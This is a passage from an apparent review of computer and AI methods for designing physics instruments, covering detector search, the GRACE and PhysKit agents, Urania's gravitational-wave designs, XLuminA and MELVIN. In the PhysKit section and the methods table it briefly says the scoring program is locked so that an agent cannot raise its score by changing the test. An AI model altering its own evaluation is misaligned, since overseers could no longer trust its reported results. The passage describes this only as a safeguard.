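S₁₀ = −3 × [95 − min(efficiency, 95) + max(resolution, 3) − 3]

with both quantities in per cent. A detector with 90 per cent efficiency and 5 per cent resolution scores −21. One percentage point of efficiency counts exactly as much as one of resolution, until the design reaches the target for either. The researchers chose this exchange rate, and a different one could favour a different layout.

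These tests are structure searches because the number, type and arrangement of the parts can all change. But the researchers fixed the overall plan, so the agent could not have replaced a calorimeter with a spectrometer. In the calorimeter, the sensors form a single row inside a block of given size, and in the spectrometer, the magnet always stays in the middle.

### Language models as designers

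Language models can propose a whole design at once and draw on what people have written about detectors. Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design*, compared them with reinforcement learning on the same calorimeter and spectrometer tasks. They gave each model the rules, the targets and a summary of the best designs so far. Each model returned a design as a list of positions and sensor types, and the same simulators as before calculated its score.

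Reinforcement learning produced better final designs, but the language models consistently proposed sensible layouts without any training on the tasks. A separate program had to correct proposals that broke the rules, for example by removing overlapping layers or cutting the list short if the sensors exceeded the budget. Without these corrections, most evaluations would have been of invalid designs. The corrections could also change the structure, so the designs did not always come entirely from the language model.

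Zoccheddu and colleagues also had a language model choose the number and types of layers, then ran a conventional optimiser for 100 iterations to adjust only the layers' positions. The models in this part of the study included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, so newer models may do better.

#### GRACE

In *GRACE*, Hill and Ryoo (2026) gave a language model a larger role. Their system reads a written request or a published paper, builds a simplified simulation of the experiment, and proposes changes to the detector's geometry and materials. It then runs the simulations, checks the results against basic physics, and selects what to test next.

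GRACE can choose among four levels of simulation. The first uses quick approximations of how a detector responds. The second adds more detailed reconstruction of the particles and takes about five times as much computation. The third uses Geant4 and takes 50 times as much computation as the first, and the fourth follows individual particles of light and takes 500 times as much. Screening 1,000 designs at the first level and checking the best ten with Geant4 would take as much computation as 1,500 first-level simulations, compared with 50,000 for running Geant4 on all the designs. Hill and Ryoo's own tests mostly used the third and fourth levels, so they provide little evidence of how well this screening works.

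In the first test, the request was for a calorimeter to measure electrons. It named four possible layouts and three crystal materials, and mentioned that CMS, a detector at CERN, uses lead tungstate crystals in towers that point towards the collision. GRACE compared the materials and selected lead tungstate, then compared a single block with pointing towers and preferred the towers. Hill and Ryoo report a 38.7 per cent improvement in average resolution, but their figures don't support this number:

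| Electron energy | Single block | Pointing towers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GeV | 3.30% | 1.68% |
| 2 GeV | 1.49% | 1.16% |
| 5 GeV | 0.95% | 1.31% |
| Average of the three | 1.91% | 1.38% |

The paper wrongly gives the block's average as 2.26 per cent. With the correct average, the improvement is about 28 per cent, but the towers are worse at the highest energy.

The second request was for a detector that lets muons through but stops other particles called pions. GRACE increased the iron in each layer from 20 to 30 centimetres, which improved pion rejection about sevenfold. GRACE had been asked to vary the thickness, so this was tuning. The improvement is also unsurprising, because if pions disappear exponentially with depth, the extra 40 centimetres of iron in total should cut the number that get through by a factor of about eleven.

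The other two tests started from papers about real detectors filled with liquid argon, which gives off light when a particle passes through. For both, GRACE proposed increasing the number of light sensors from 75 to 100. The real DarkSide-50, a dark matter detector, had only 38 sensors, so the baseline did not match the published design. In the DarkSide-50 simulations, the light signal at the highest energy tripled even though the sensor area grew by only a third, which suggests a fault in the simulation or analysis. For ProtoDUNE, a prototype neutrino detector, GRACE predicted a 33 per cent gain without simulating the new design, by assuming that the light signal would grow in proportion to the number of sensors.

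In all four tests, GRACE refined human concepts by choosing between layouts named in the request, making iron thicker or adding more of the same sensors. Hill and Ryoo acknowledge that its improvements follow well-understood principles. They also note that the DarkSide team switched to a different kind of light sensor for its next detector, a change that GRACE did not propose. GRACE's geometry program supports only boxes, cylindrical barrels and pointing towers, so GRACE could not have tested any other kind of layout.

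#### The Maryland case studies

Physicists at the University of Maryland used language-model agents on six problems from their own laboratory. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes PhysKit, a framework in which an agent repeatedly proposes a solution, scores it and records what it learned. The researchers agree on the goal and the scoring program beforehand and then lock them, so the agent cannot raise its score by changing the test.

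| Case study | What the agent could change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping electric currents | Design and training of a neural network | About 33% less error than the team's earlier network |
| Light from a crystal defect | Energy levels and transitions in a theoretical model | A closer fit than the published models |
| Microwave device | Layout, base material and copper dimensions | A cross-shaped design, tested only in simulation |
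| Pulse sequences for quantum sensors | Number and order of pulses | Lower simulated error than published sequences |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer | Settings of a working instrument | Frequency precision of about 1 hertz |
| Array of tiny magnets | Method of fitting the data | The direction of each of 2,178 magnets |

Only the microwave device involved designing hardware. It sends circularly polarised microwaves, whose field rotates, to a small flake of boron nitride that senses magnetic fields. The program scored each design by the field strength at the flake for a given amplifier power, using the weaker of the two directions of rotation because the device has to work in both. The agent could choose any layout that fitted on the sample stage, left a clear view of the flake and had no copper strip or gap narrower than 100 micrometres.

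Over six days, the agent ran 418 simulations of 313 different designs, and the researchers twice had to correct its physics. Its final design was a symmetrical copper cross. Another group had already published a cross-shaped device, without enough detail to reproduce it, and Reed and colleagues describe their result as an extension of that concept. The new cross produced 2.7 times the field of the best design from the agent's first round, but this doesn't show how it compares with the earlier group's device.

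The agent found one structural change that the researchers had not expected, a hole about one millimetre wide in the copper sheet beneath the flake. The hole strengthened the field by 3 to 15 per cent, probably because it removed a current that opposed the main one. The improvement appeared in all 13 pairs of designs that differed only in the hole and had copper strips of the final width. The hole changed one part of a familiar layout. The design also reflects 81 per cent of the incoming power, and none of the 4,896 circuits the agent tried reduced this enough.

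The agent in the pulse-sequence study had far more freedom, but it chose the steps of a measurement rather than the equipment. Each step could be a pause or one of four pulses, and a sequence could have up to 96 steps. That allows about 10⁶⁷ sequences of the maximum length. The search stalled after three hours, and its largest single improvement came after a researcher told the agent to consult the literature.

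The highest-scoring sequence, which came from a separate reasoning model, had 753 times less error than the published benchmark. But it did worse than the benchmark once the simulation included modest random differences between the spins, as in a real sample. A lower-scoring sequence had 15 to 27 times less error than the benchmark in the same test. The researchers found it because they had also checked promising sequences under 23 other conditions, and it had beaten the benchmark in every one.

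In the spectrometer study, the agent worked on real equipment, but it followed a fixed eight-step procedure and only tuned the settings. It reached its first scored measurement in 3.2 hours, compared with about ten hours of an expert's attention. A later audit found that it had stopped increasing one setting while the results were still improving.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it may change | Simulator it needs | Typical failure |
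|---|---|---|---|
| Random assembly (MELVIN) | Which parts are present, their order and their paths | Fast, because most trials fail | Large setups take too long to find |
| Gradient search in a template (Urania) | Settings, and which parts of the template are active | One that gives slopes, or is fast enough to estimate them | Gets stuck, or stops before two parts begin to work together |
| Evolutionary search (GENETIS) | Whatever its lists describe, which was only an antenna's shape in 2021 | Any that gives a score, run once for each new design | Combines good designs into bad ones, or loses variety |
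| Reinforcement learning (calorimeter and spectrometer) | Number, type and position of parts within a fixed plan | Very fast, because training takes many designs | Needs too many trials, or settles on a mediocre policy |
| Language-model agents (GRACE and PhysKit) | Anything that the instructions and software allow | Reliable and protected from changes by the agent | Returns to familiar concepts, or trusts a faulty result |

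## Telling a better structure from better settings

A design can beat a human one without having a better structure. Most structure searches also adjust settings, so an improvement may come from the settings, the structure or both.

In the mirror example, suppose the human design is a Michelson interferometer with a beam splitter that reflects only 20 per cent of the light. The steepest slope of its signal is 0.29. A program that returned the cavity, with a slope of about 6.2, would improve the result about 21-fold. Setting the Michelson's beam splitter to 50 per cent raises its slope to 0.45, so tuning accounts for a factor of 1.6 and the new structure accounts for the remaining factor of nearly 14. If the program had returned the Michelson with a 50 per cent beam splitter, it would still have beaten the human design, but with the same structure.

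Researchers can separate the effect of structure from that of settings by tuning the human design for the same objective and under the same limits before they compare it with the new one. If the tuning has found the best possible settings, only a different structure can do better. The same control applies to evolved antennas and learned particle detectors.

### Tuning LIGO Voyager for each target

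Krenn and colleagues used a tuned baseline in their search for gravitational-wave detector designs, posted as a preprint in 2023 and published in *Physical Review X* in April 2025. The gains below come from the preprint. The team described LIGO Voyager with more than 50 adjustable settings and optimised them with gradient-based methods, separately for each frequency band.

The separate tuning matters because Voyager is a general-purpose detector. A design specialised for supernovae should beat it between 200 and 1,000 Hz, but Voyager might do much better there if its settings also favoured that band. Adhikari's group had tuned a fixed layout before. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity, Richardson, Adhikari and others used Bayesian optimisation in 2022 to adjust the settings of LIGO A+, an upgrade of the present detectors.

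The table shows the largest improvement in sensitivity that the best new design achieved in each band. The last column divides the gain over the original Voyager by the gain over the tuned one.

| Target | Gain over tuned Voyager | Gain over original Voyager | Gain that tuning alone suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 4.2 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| Early black holes | 2.2 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
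| Supernovae | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Neutron-star post-mergers | 5.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |

The division works because, at any one frequency,

h_original / h_new = (h_original / h_tuned) × (h_tuned / h_new)

where h is the strain sensitivity and lower is better. The first factor on the right is the gain from tuning Voyager, and the second is the gain from replacing its structure.

In three of the four bands, the new structure seems to have contributed more than tuning. The exception is the band for early black holes, where tuning contributed about twice as much as structure. This band had the largest overall gain, 9.5, but comparison with the tuned baseline shows that its gain from structure was the smallest of the four.

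These figures are only indicative, because the two maxima in a band may lie at different frequencies. Tuning can also make a detector worse at one frequency in order to improve it at another. An invented example with two frequencies shows the problem:

| | Original noise | Tuned noise | New design's noise | Gain over original | Gain over tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frequency | 10 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
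| Second frequency | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The largest gains are 5 and 3, a ratio of about 1.7. But tuning improved the detector by a factor of 2.5 at the first frequency and made it worse at the second.

The division gives a lower limit on the gain from tuning, because the largest total gain cannot exceed the product of the largest gains from tuning and structure. If both maxima in a band belong to the same new design, tuning must have improved Voyager by at least the figure in the last column at some frequency. For early black holes, this means that tuning gained a factor of at least 4.3 somewhere in the band, while the new structure never gained more than 2.2. In the other bands, tuning may have contributed more than the table suggests.

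### Peak gains and the number of detectable events

A design's largest gain in sensitivity may apply to only a small part of the frequency band. The best supernova design is up to 4.0 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager, but only 1.6 times as sensitive on average across the band. For neutron-star post-mergers, the average gain is 4.1 times, fairly close to the maximum of 5.3.

The average is a better guide to how many events a detector would observe. A gravitational wave's amplitude is inversely proportional to distance, so a detector that is g times as sensitive can detect the same kind of event g times as far away. The volume of space it covers grows by a factor of g³, and so does the number of events if they are spread evenly. Krenn and colleagues estimate that the expected rate would rise by a factor of 3.8 for supernovae and 68.7 for post-mergers. Apart from rounding, these are the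 cubes of 1.6 and 4.1.

Cubing the sensitivity gain to get the gain in volume also magnifies any error in the choice of baseline. If an untuned baseline made the sensitivity gain look 1.7 times too large across a whole band, the gain in volume would look about five times too large.

Later figures are somewhat lower. In a 2024 conference abstract, Krenn and colleagues put the increase in observable volume at up to 50-fold, which means detecting events 3.7 times as far away. Caltech Experimental Gravity gives the same figure for the best post-merger design compared with the tuned Voyager. For black-hole mergers, it estimates that the broadband designs increase the volume only two- to fivefold, or the distance 1.3 to 1.7 times. This increase in distance is much less than the maximum broadband gain of 4.2, partly because the best broadband design improves mostly at low frequencies.

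Press coverage does not always say which of the two baselines was used. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* (Kuthunur, 2025) reports the supernova gain of 1.6 as an improvement over Voyager but does not mention that the researchers had tuned Voyager first. The average gain over the original Voyager should be larger, but it would be weaker evidence for the new structure.

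### The Detector Zoo and thermal noise

Krenn and colleagues collected the successful designs in a public repository, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo. The preprint gives a total of 50, but its breakdown by target adds up to 59: 7 broadband designs, 10 for early black holes, 3 for supernovae and 39 for post-mergers. The caption to its chart of the collection also gives 59. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, a release the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light issued after the paper came out, still gives 50.

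This discrepancy hardly affects the argument, because one design that beats a properly tuned baseline is enough to show that its structure is better. Neither total is a count of separate ideas. Two thirds of the 59 designs are for post-mergers, and the collection includes variations in the detector's position, the limits on path lengths and the sources of noise. Most of the designs the team analysed share the same unusual arm arrangement.

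The gains in the table are also for the full designs. Krenn and colleagues accepted a twofold loss of sensitivity to get a simpler version of the post-merger detector.

Thermal noise matters much more than the count. The main comparison leaves out the thermal vibration of the mirror coatings, which the preprint covers in an appendix. Independent noises add as squares, so a source of noise that the new structure doesn't reduce can hide much of its advantage. Suppose that at some frequency the tuned Voyager has a quantum noise of 1 and a thermal noise of 0.5. If a new design reduces the quantum noise by a factor of 4.2 and leaves the thermal noise unchanged, the total improves by only

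√(1² + 0.5²) / √(0.24² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.0

The risk is greatest at low frequencies, where thermal and seismic noise dominate, according to Krenn and colleagues. It affects the early-black-hole designs and much of the broadband improvement. They acknowledge that physicists would need better mirror coatings to take full advantage of the broadband design. But the Zoo also contains designs that beat the Voyager baseline with thermal and seismic noise included, so the benefit of a new structure doesn't depend entirely on leaving that noise out.

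Caltech Experimental Gravity gives a different account. It lists coating thermal noise as part of the search's objective and laser fluctuations as something still to add, which is the reverse of the preprint. It also reports that the simplified designs have similar or lower thermal noise than Voyager. Feng and colleagues, whose 2026 system searches the same kind of grid, calculate sensitivity as

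h(f) = √[N² + (4 × 10⁻⁹ A)² + (10⁻⁸ f B)²] / D

Here N is the quantum noise, A and B are the detector's responses to changes in the laser's amplitude and frequency, and D is its response to a gravitational wave. The formula matches the preprint's description, which includes laser noise and leaves out thermal noise.

Krenn and colleagues included the same sources of noise when they calculated the sensitivity of the tuned Voyager and the new designs. Leaving out thermal noise therefore casts more doubt on the size of the gains than on whether they come from structure. It could still somewhat affect how much of the gains can be credited to structure, because Voyager's best settings might change if the score included thermal noise.

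### Unequal effort and the choice of human design

Krenn and colleagues describe the tuning of their baseline as extensive, but a gradient-based search over 50 settings can stop at a local optimum. If it did, any improvement that the tuning missed would look like a benefit of the new structure.

This can happen easily. In the quick Differometor tests described earlier, only about a third of the runs beat the original Voyager, so a good baseline needs many starting points. Given the size of Urania's search, the team probably looked for new structures more thoroughly than it tuned the old one.

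Too little searching can also make a larger design space look worse than a smaller one. A 3×3 grid can closely approximate a 1×1 grid, so its best design should be about as good or better. But in the five-day Finesse searches by Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues, the best 3×3 design found was about 750 times less sensitive than the best 1×1 design found.

The two grids had the same amount of computing time, but each 3×3 design received only 2,189 optimisation steps, compared with 73,001 for each 1×1 design. The search took more than 32 hours on the 3×3 grid to reach a sensitivity that it reached in 70 minutes on the 1×1 grid. Someone who saw only the final scores might wrongly conclude that the extra structures were useless.

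Equal computing time is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. Researchers could start both searches from many settings and record how the best score improves with each simulator run. If the tuned human design stops improving at about the same score from many starting points, and the gap remains, a better structure becomes the most likely explanation. Klimesch and Krenn propose making gravitational-wave detector design a benchmark for algorithms. Such a benchmark could set the same objective, limits and computing budget for everyone.

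More tuning doesn't help if the baseline has the wrong structure. A design that beats the tuned Voyager is better than Voyager's layout under any settings, but it may not be better than every other layout that people have proposed. The researchers who build a search usually choose the baseline too, and they may overlook a stronger competitor or pick a baseline that suits a different purpose.

Voyager is a more obvious competitor for the broadband designs than for the post-merger designs. Krenn and colleagues note that the arm arrangement in most of the designs they analysed resembles one proposed by the physicist Ronald Drever in 1983. Other physicists had recently proposed a similar arrangement for neutron-star post-mergers, to overcome a limit on the Michelson interferometer's performance at high frequencies. A stricter test would also tune that human design for 800 to 3,000 Hz, much as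 Miao and colleagues tuned each of their eight interferometers with the same cost function. If it matched the machine's post-merger designs, the search would have rediscovered a good structure rather than found a better one.

If a design beats a tuned baseline, some difference in structure helps, but the comparison doesn't show which one. Even a striking difference may not be the cause. When Krenn and colleagues put Voyager's arm arrangement into their broadband design, the optical response stayed the same.

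### Rediscovering known techniques in microscopy

Researchers can also test a search on a problem that people have already solved. If the program finds the known solution, then its encoding can represent that solution, its simulator scores it highly, and its search method can reach it. If the program misses the known solution, its failure to beat the human design is only weak evidence that no better design exists.

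Rediscovering a known design cannot show that a program will find anything new. The researchers know the answer when they choose the components and the objective, so the result depends on how much those choices help the program. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light reports that Urania's designs contained many known techniques. This is encouraging because the team had asked for sensitive detectors, not for those techniques.

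Rodríguez, Arlt and colleagues (2023), in *XLuminA*, set up rediscovery tests for a program that designs light microscopes. They were interested in super-resolution, a group of techniques that reveal details too small for an ordinary microscope, whose resolution is limited by how light spreads. They published a later version as *Automated discovery of experimental designs in super-resolution microscopy with XLuminA* (2024).

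XLuminA uses a template like the one for gravitational-wave detectors. The template contains light sources, beam splitters, wave plates that change the light's polarisation, and detectors behind strong lenses. It also has spatial light modulators, which are screens whose pixels each shift the light's phase by an adjustable amount. In one solution that Rodríguez and colleagues found, three beam splitters closed off paths by sending more than 99 per cent of the light in one direction.

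The full template has 9 beam splitters, 48 modulators and 24 wave plates. If each beam splitter has three possible states and every other part is either on or off, the number of structures is

3⁹ × 2⁴⁸ × 2²⁴

Rodríguez and colleagues give the result as 2 × 10²⁰, but the formula comes to about 9 × 10²⁵. Most of their tests used much smaller versions with 10⁵ to 10⁷ structures. One test on a 6×6 grid had about 10¹⁸.

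For the super-resolution tests, the program minimises

L = A / I

where A is the number of camera pixels brighter than a chosen threshold and I is their total brightness. If 10 units of light fall evenly on 10 pixels, L is 1. If the same light falls on 4 pixels, L is 0.4. The program calculates L at each detector and favours the best one, so the search also chooses where in the template to form the spot.

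| Known technique | What the program could adjust | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold magnifier | Two modulators and three distances, about 2 million settings | Correct magnification with unusual distances |
| STED with supplied masks | Beam splitters, distances and wave plates, 25 settings | A route through the standard spiral mask |
| Sharp focus with supplied masks | The same 25 settings | A spot close to the original in size |
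| STED with adjustable masks | The modulators as well, about 4 million settings | Performance similar to the original |
| Sharp focus with adjustable masks | The modulators as well, about 6 million settings | A larger spot than the original |

The magnifier tested tuning rather than structure search, because the researchers fixed the order of the parts. The standard design separates two lenses by the sum of their focal lengths, so the middle distance equals the sum of the two outer distances. The program set the outer distances to 10.14 and 7.54 centimetres, which in the standard design would require a middle distance of 17.68 centimetres, but it set the middle distance to 5.46. The modulators' patterns resembled those of lenses, and the setup correctly inverted and enlarged images that were not in its training data.

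STED, or stimulated emission depletion, uses one laser beam to make fluorescent molecules glow and a second, doughnut-shaped beam to suppress the glow everywhere except in the centre. In the first STED test, Rodríguez and colleagues placed fixed masks at random positions in the template, including one with the spiral pattern that normally produces the doughnut. The search found a route that sent the second beam through this mask, but the team had already supplied the mask itself, which was the most important part.

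The team then made every pixel of the masks adjustable. The search again produced a doughnut, this time without a ready-made spiral. This result is stronger, but the researchers had also built the second beam's effect into the simulator, so the program rediscovered how to shape the beams but did not come up with the idea of using one beam to suppress the glow from another.

The sharp-focus technique, which Dorn, Quabis and Leuchs published in 2003, produces a very small spot by tightly focusing a beam with a special pattern of polarisation. The program combined the original polarisation converter with the spiral mask from STED when it was supplied with masks, and found a different pattern of concentric rings when the masks were adjustable. Both solutions avoided the original's side lobes, weaker peaks beside the central spot that can spoil an image. A program can therefore achieve the same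 goal with a different design, and researchers have to decide whether that counts as rediscovery.

### A new microscope without a tuned baseline

Rodríguez and colleagues also let the program search for a smaller spot without aiming at a particular known technique. It found a setup combining a doughnut-shaped second beam with a more sharply focused first beam, which nobody had described before, as far as the team knows. In simulation, its spot covered 9.45 per cent less area than those of both STED and the sharp-focus technique, so a round spot would be only about 5 per cent narrower.

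The team argues that even a small improvement over a well-established technique points to unexplored physics. This argument is convincing only if tuning the established technique could not produce the same improvement. The STED reference was a simulation with the standard spiral mask, whereas the search could adjust about four million settings. Some of the 9.45 per cent improvement might therefore come from small adjustments to the masks.

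Structure is also harder to separate from settings here than in a gravitational-wave detector. Each pixel's phase is a setting, but together the pixels can make a modulator behave like a lens, a spiral mask or a plain sheet of glass. A fair baseline could keep STED's two beams and its spiral mask, and let the pixels' phases depart only slightly from that pattern. Rodríguez and colleagues could then tune this version for the same objective, with as many starting points and simulator runs as the new design had. If its spot were still larger than the new design's, the new combination of beams would be a much more likely cause of the improvement.

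## Working out why a machine-found setup works

A fair comparison can show that a new structure performs better without showing why. Physicists have to work out the reason separately, and so far they have done most of this by hand.

Tuning seldom leaves physicists unsure why a setup works. When the optimiser raised the reflectivity of the Michelson interferometer's beam splitter from 20 to 50 per cent, the improvement followed from the factor R(1 − R), and the beam splitter had the same function as before. A structure search can put parts where nobody has put them before, so even their purpose may be unclear. In the Theseus paper, Krenn and colleagues note that most uses of AI in the natural sciences produce optimised parameters, whereas they wanted designs that would teach physicists new concepts.

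A concept can be more useful than the design it came from, because physicists can apply it elsewhere without running another search. The Theseus paper uses a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, under which scientists understand a phenomenon if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. In the mirror example, someone who understands the cavity can predict without the formula that more reflective mirrors will make its signal steeper.

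*Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* classified design algorithms by what they had contributed to science. Only MELVIN, whose creators wrote the survey, was placed in the top class, for programs that had led to both laboratory experiments and new concepts. A program one class below built setups from identical optical blocks, each with eight adjustable settings, and added another block whenever tuning the settings wasn't enough. Its design for a quantum-cloning experiment worked in the laboratory with an average fidelity above 98 per cent, but the program had not yet led to a new concept.

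### From a crowded grid to a readable design

Physicists usually work through four steps:

1. Remove the parts that have little or no effect.
2. Group the remaining parts by function.
3. Test each group by changing or replacing it and recalculating the performance.
4. Restate the idea without the original hardware, so that others can use it elsewhere.

For the gravitational-wave designs, the first step began with Urania's automatic pruning, which Krenn and colleagues then continued by hand. Where a stretch of the light path carried almost no signal, they replaced it with a laser of the same strength and phase. Some short cavities only shifted the phase of the light, so a single mirror could replace each one.

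The team also shortened long cavities. A cavity of length L responds to a band of frequencies about c/(2LF) wide, where c is the speed of light and F is the finesse, which rises with the number of round trips light makes before leaking out. A 1-kilometre cavity with a finesse of 1,000 has a bandwidth of 150 Hz, and so does a 100-metre cavity with a finesse of 10,000, which takes up much less space but needs better mirrors. After these changes, the team retuned the simplified design.

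The remaining parts fell into a few groups by function. The transducer turns the stretching of space into a change in the light. Filter cavities adjust the light differently at different frequencies. Optomechanical cavities contain mirrors with so little mass that the pressure of the laser beam moves them noticeably.

A simulator allows tests that no laboratory could perform. To find out what the 10-gram mirrors in the supernova design were doing, Krenn and colleagues gave every mirror infinite mass so that light could not move it. By comparing this version with the original, they found that the moving mirrors amplified the signal about a thousandfold but raised the quantum noise only slightly. They identified this as a new form of the optical spring, an effect in which light pressure pulls a mirror back towards a certain position, as a spring would.

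### Two lasers and a beam splitter at the corner

Most of the designs examined have a transducer that looks quite different from LIGO's. In Voyager, a single 152-watt laser shines on a central beam splitter, which divides the light between the arms. In the new arrangement, two lasers shine into the arms from their far ends, through the highly reflective end mirrors, towards a beam splitter at the corner of the L. The broadband version uses two 36-watt lasers, whose combined power is less than half that of Voyager's laser.

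The two lasers are exactly out of step, with the crests of one beam matching the troughs of the other. A gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, which shifts the phases of the two beams by a small amount δ in opposite directions. If each beam has amplitude A, the light from the two arms is

A e^(iδ) ≈ A + iAδ

−A e^(−iδ) ≈ −A + iAδ

The terms A and −A are the carrier, the steady laser light present even without a gravitational wave. The terms iAδ are the signal. Adding the two beams cancels the carrier and doubles the signal, leaving 2iAδ. Cancelling the carrier also protects the detector from too much light.

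The carrier has opposite signs at the two outputs of the corner beam splitter. The broadband design closes one output with a highly reflective mirror, which sends that light back to combine with the light at the other output. The supernova and post-merger designs leave both outputs open and use the carrier to drive their optomechanical cavities.

In the broadband design, the beam splitter transmits only 4.8 per cent of the light and reflects most of the rest from one arm into the other. It therefore recycles both the laser light and the signal, whereas Voyager needs a separate mirror for each. The design also has one fewer quantity to control than a Michelson interferometer.

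However, the lasers have to stay precisely in phase opposition. If one drifts by a small phase ε, the carriers no longer cancel and leave a remainder of about iAε. In this simple calculation, that remainder is identical to the signal from a gravitational wave with δ = ε/2. Krenn and colleagues warn that locking two lasers well enough might be difficult with current technology. They suggest splitting the beam of a single laser near the corner and steering the halves into the arms with extra mirrors, so that both halves share the same fluctuations.

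This doesn't explain the broadband design's higher sensitivity, although it is the most noticeable difference from Voyager. The earlier replacement test showed that Voyager's arms give the same optical response. When the team removed the optics between the arms and the detector, the designs responded like an ordinary Michelson interferometer.

### Where the extra sensitivity comes from

The broadband design sends the signal through a filter cavity 3 kilometres long. Krenn and colleagues compare its effect to variational readout, a technique for cancelling radiation-pressure noise. Let a and p be the random fluctuations in the amplitude and phase of the light entering the interferometer. In a simple model, the light that comes out has

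amplitude fluctuation = a

phase fluctuation = p − Ka + signal

where K is the same quantity as in the formula for quantum noise. The term Ka is the radiation-pressure noise, and a detector that measures only the phase picks it up. But if it measures the phase plus K times the amplitude, the two terms containing a cancel, leaving p plus the signal. K depends on frequency, so the proportions have to change with frequency too, and the filter cavity can do this. The output filters in the comparison by Miao and colleagues rely on the same principle.

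Two results support this explanation. The design's quantum noise doesn't grow without limit as the frequency approaches zero, and amplitude fluctuations hardly reach the detector at any frequency. The search also added a weak optical spring to the known technique. A Faraday isolator creates the spring by returning a little light from the filter cavity to the interferometer. This makes the design 1.4 times as sensitive at 30 Hz as it would be with a completely sealed filter cavity.

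Caltech Experimental Gravity's web page explains the same design differently, attributing the improvement to a form of internal signal recycling that widens the detector's bandwidth. The preprint's explanation is more convincing because it comes with these calculations, but the disagreement shows that knowing a design works doesn't establish why it works.

### Adhikari's account and the estimate of 10 to 15 per cent

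Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first outputs "were really not comprehensible by people". They were too complicated and had no apparent symmetry. The researchers found ways to clean them up, but Adhikari said he would still have called such a design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him.

The team took months to work out what the program had done. According to Quanta, the program had added a three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the detector, and light circulated in the ring before leaving. The team realised that the design probably used theoretical principles for reducing quantum noise, which Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally.

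Quanta doesn't name the theory. The length of the ring matches that of the filter cavity in the broadband design, which suggests the theory is variational readout. The preprint cites a paper by Kimble, Levin, Matsko, Thorne and Vyatchanin for that technique, and a 1999 paper by Braginsky and Khalili for optical springs. Both papers have Russian authors, so Adhikari could have meant either idea.

He estimated that if the insights had been available when LIGO was being built, its sensitivity would have been 10 to 15 per cent better "all along". This is not a measured improvement or a prediction for a particular upgrade. A picture caption in the same article leaves out the condition and says the new layout would make the detectors 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive.

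The estimate is also separate from the broadband design's maximum gain of 4.2, which was simulated relative to the tuned Voyager, a future detector. Adhikari doesn't give a frequency band or a calculation for the estimate in the article. If the estimated gain applied to the whole signal from a given kind of event, LIGO would have covered 33 to 52 per cent more space and detected correspondingly more of those events.

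### Entanglement by path identity

Krenn at first suspected that another idea from a structure search was a programming error. According to Ananthaswamy's Scientific American article, he was looking through printouts from MELVIN in early 2016 when he saw a solution that he thought could not exist.

MELVIN started with two crystals, each emitting pairs of photons entangled in three dimensions. Two such pairs should give entanglement in at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* reports that the program ran for about 50,000 processor-hours and found 21 kinds of entanglement, one of which exceeded that limit by reaching ten dimensions.

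The limit was based on the assumption that each crystal emits one pair. In the strange setup, both pairs could also come from the same crystal, either the first or the second, and the quantum state was a superposition of all three cases. The setup implicitly used a technique that Zou, Wang and Mandel had demonstrated in 1991. The technique was not in MELVIN's toolbox, and Krenn and his co-authors had never heard of it.

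In the 1991 experiment, a photon pair could come from either of two crystals. The first sends its photons into paths a and b, and the second into c and d, so the state is

(|a⟩|b⟩ + |c⟩|d⟩) / √2

If the experimenters align path b so that it runs exactly along path d, the state becomes

(|a⟩ + |c⟩) |d⟩ / √2

The photon in d no longer reveals which crystal produced the pair, so its partner is in a superposition of a and c. The review *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity* (2021) traces the principles of path identity to three experiments from the early 1990s, including this one.

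If both photons' paths overlap, the crystals can suppress each other's output. Suppose each crystal alone produces 1,000 pairs per second. Together they produce 2,000(1 + cos φ) pairs per second, where φ is an adjustable phase between the two possibilities, so the rate varies from 0 to 4,000.

Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016) describe in *Entanglement by Path Identity* how they isolated the idea in MELVIN's solution. They first let the program explicitly overlap the paths of photons from several crystals, and removed beam splitters and other ways of mixing photons. It still found high-dimensional entanglement using only crystals and parts that change a photon's mode. They then allowed only two polarisations and no trigger photon, and the program again found a solution, which was simple enough to reveal the principle that crystals that produce no entanglement individually can produce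 it together if their photon pairs end up in identical paths.

The four-source graph described earlier is an example. The traditional method sends photons from two crystals into a polarising beam splitter to remove the information about their origin. *Colloquium* (2026), a review of quantum information processing with identical particles, explains that with path identity, this information is absent from the moment the setup creates the photons.

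The physicists could now design new experiments without MELVIN. Four paths can form pairs in three ways: ab and cd, ac and bd, or ad and bc. Krenn and colleagues proposed three layers of two crystals, one layer for each pairing. Holograms between the layers give the photons from each layer a different twist. The result is a four-photon GHZ state in three dimensions,

|0000⟩ + |1111⟩ + |2222⟩

Their preprint also proposed a six-photon version in five dimensions, with five layers of three crystals, but this generalisation fails. Six paths can form three pairs in 15 ways, and only five of these correspond to the layers. The other ten are unwanted combinations that also send one photon into each path, such as the crystals that join a to b, c to e, and d to f, which are in three different layers. If all the crystals are equally strong, only a third of the six-photon events belong to the intended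 state.

While developing the idea, the physicists noticed a connection to graph theory, which made clear the limit on six-vertex graphs described earlier. According to *AI Finds A Way*, people have since used graph theory to discover new forms of quantum interference, and several groups have observed some of the predicted effects.

In *Computer-inspired concept for high-dimensional multipartite quantum gates*, Gao, Erhard and colleagues (2019) used MELVIN's output to develop another concept, for operations on several photons with more than two possible values each. One of their ideas was to store the information about the whole operation in an extra quantum state that the parties share. The researchers set the search criteria to let through near misses, because they had learned that people could often turn them into full solutions.

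### Meta-design: programs that describe a whole family of experiments

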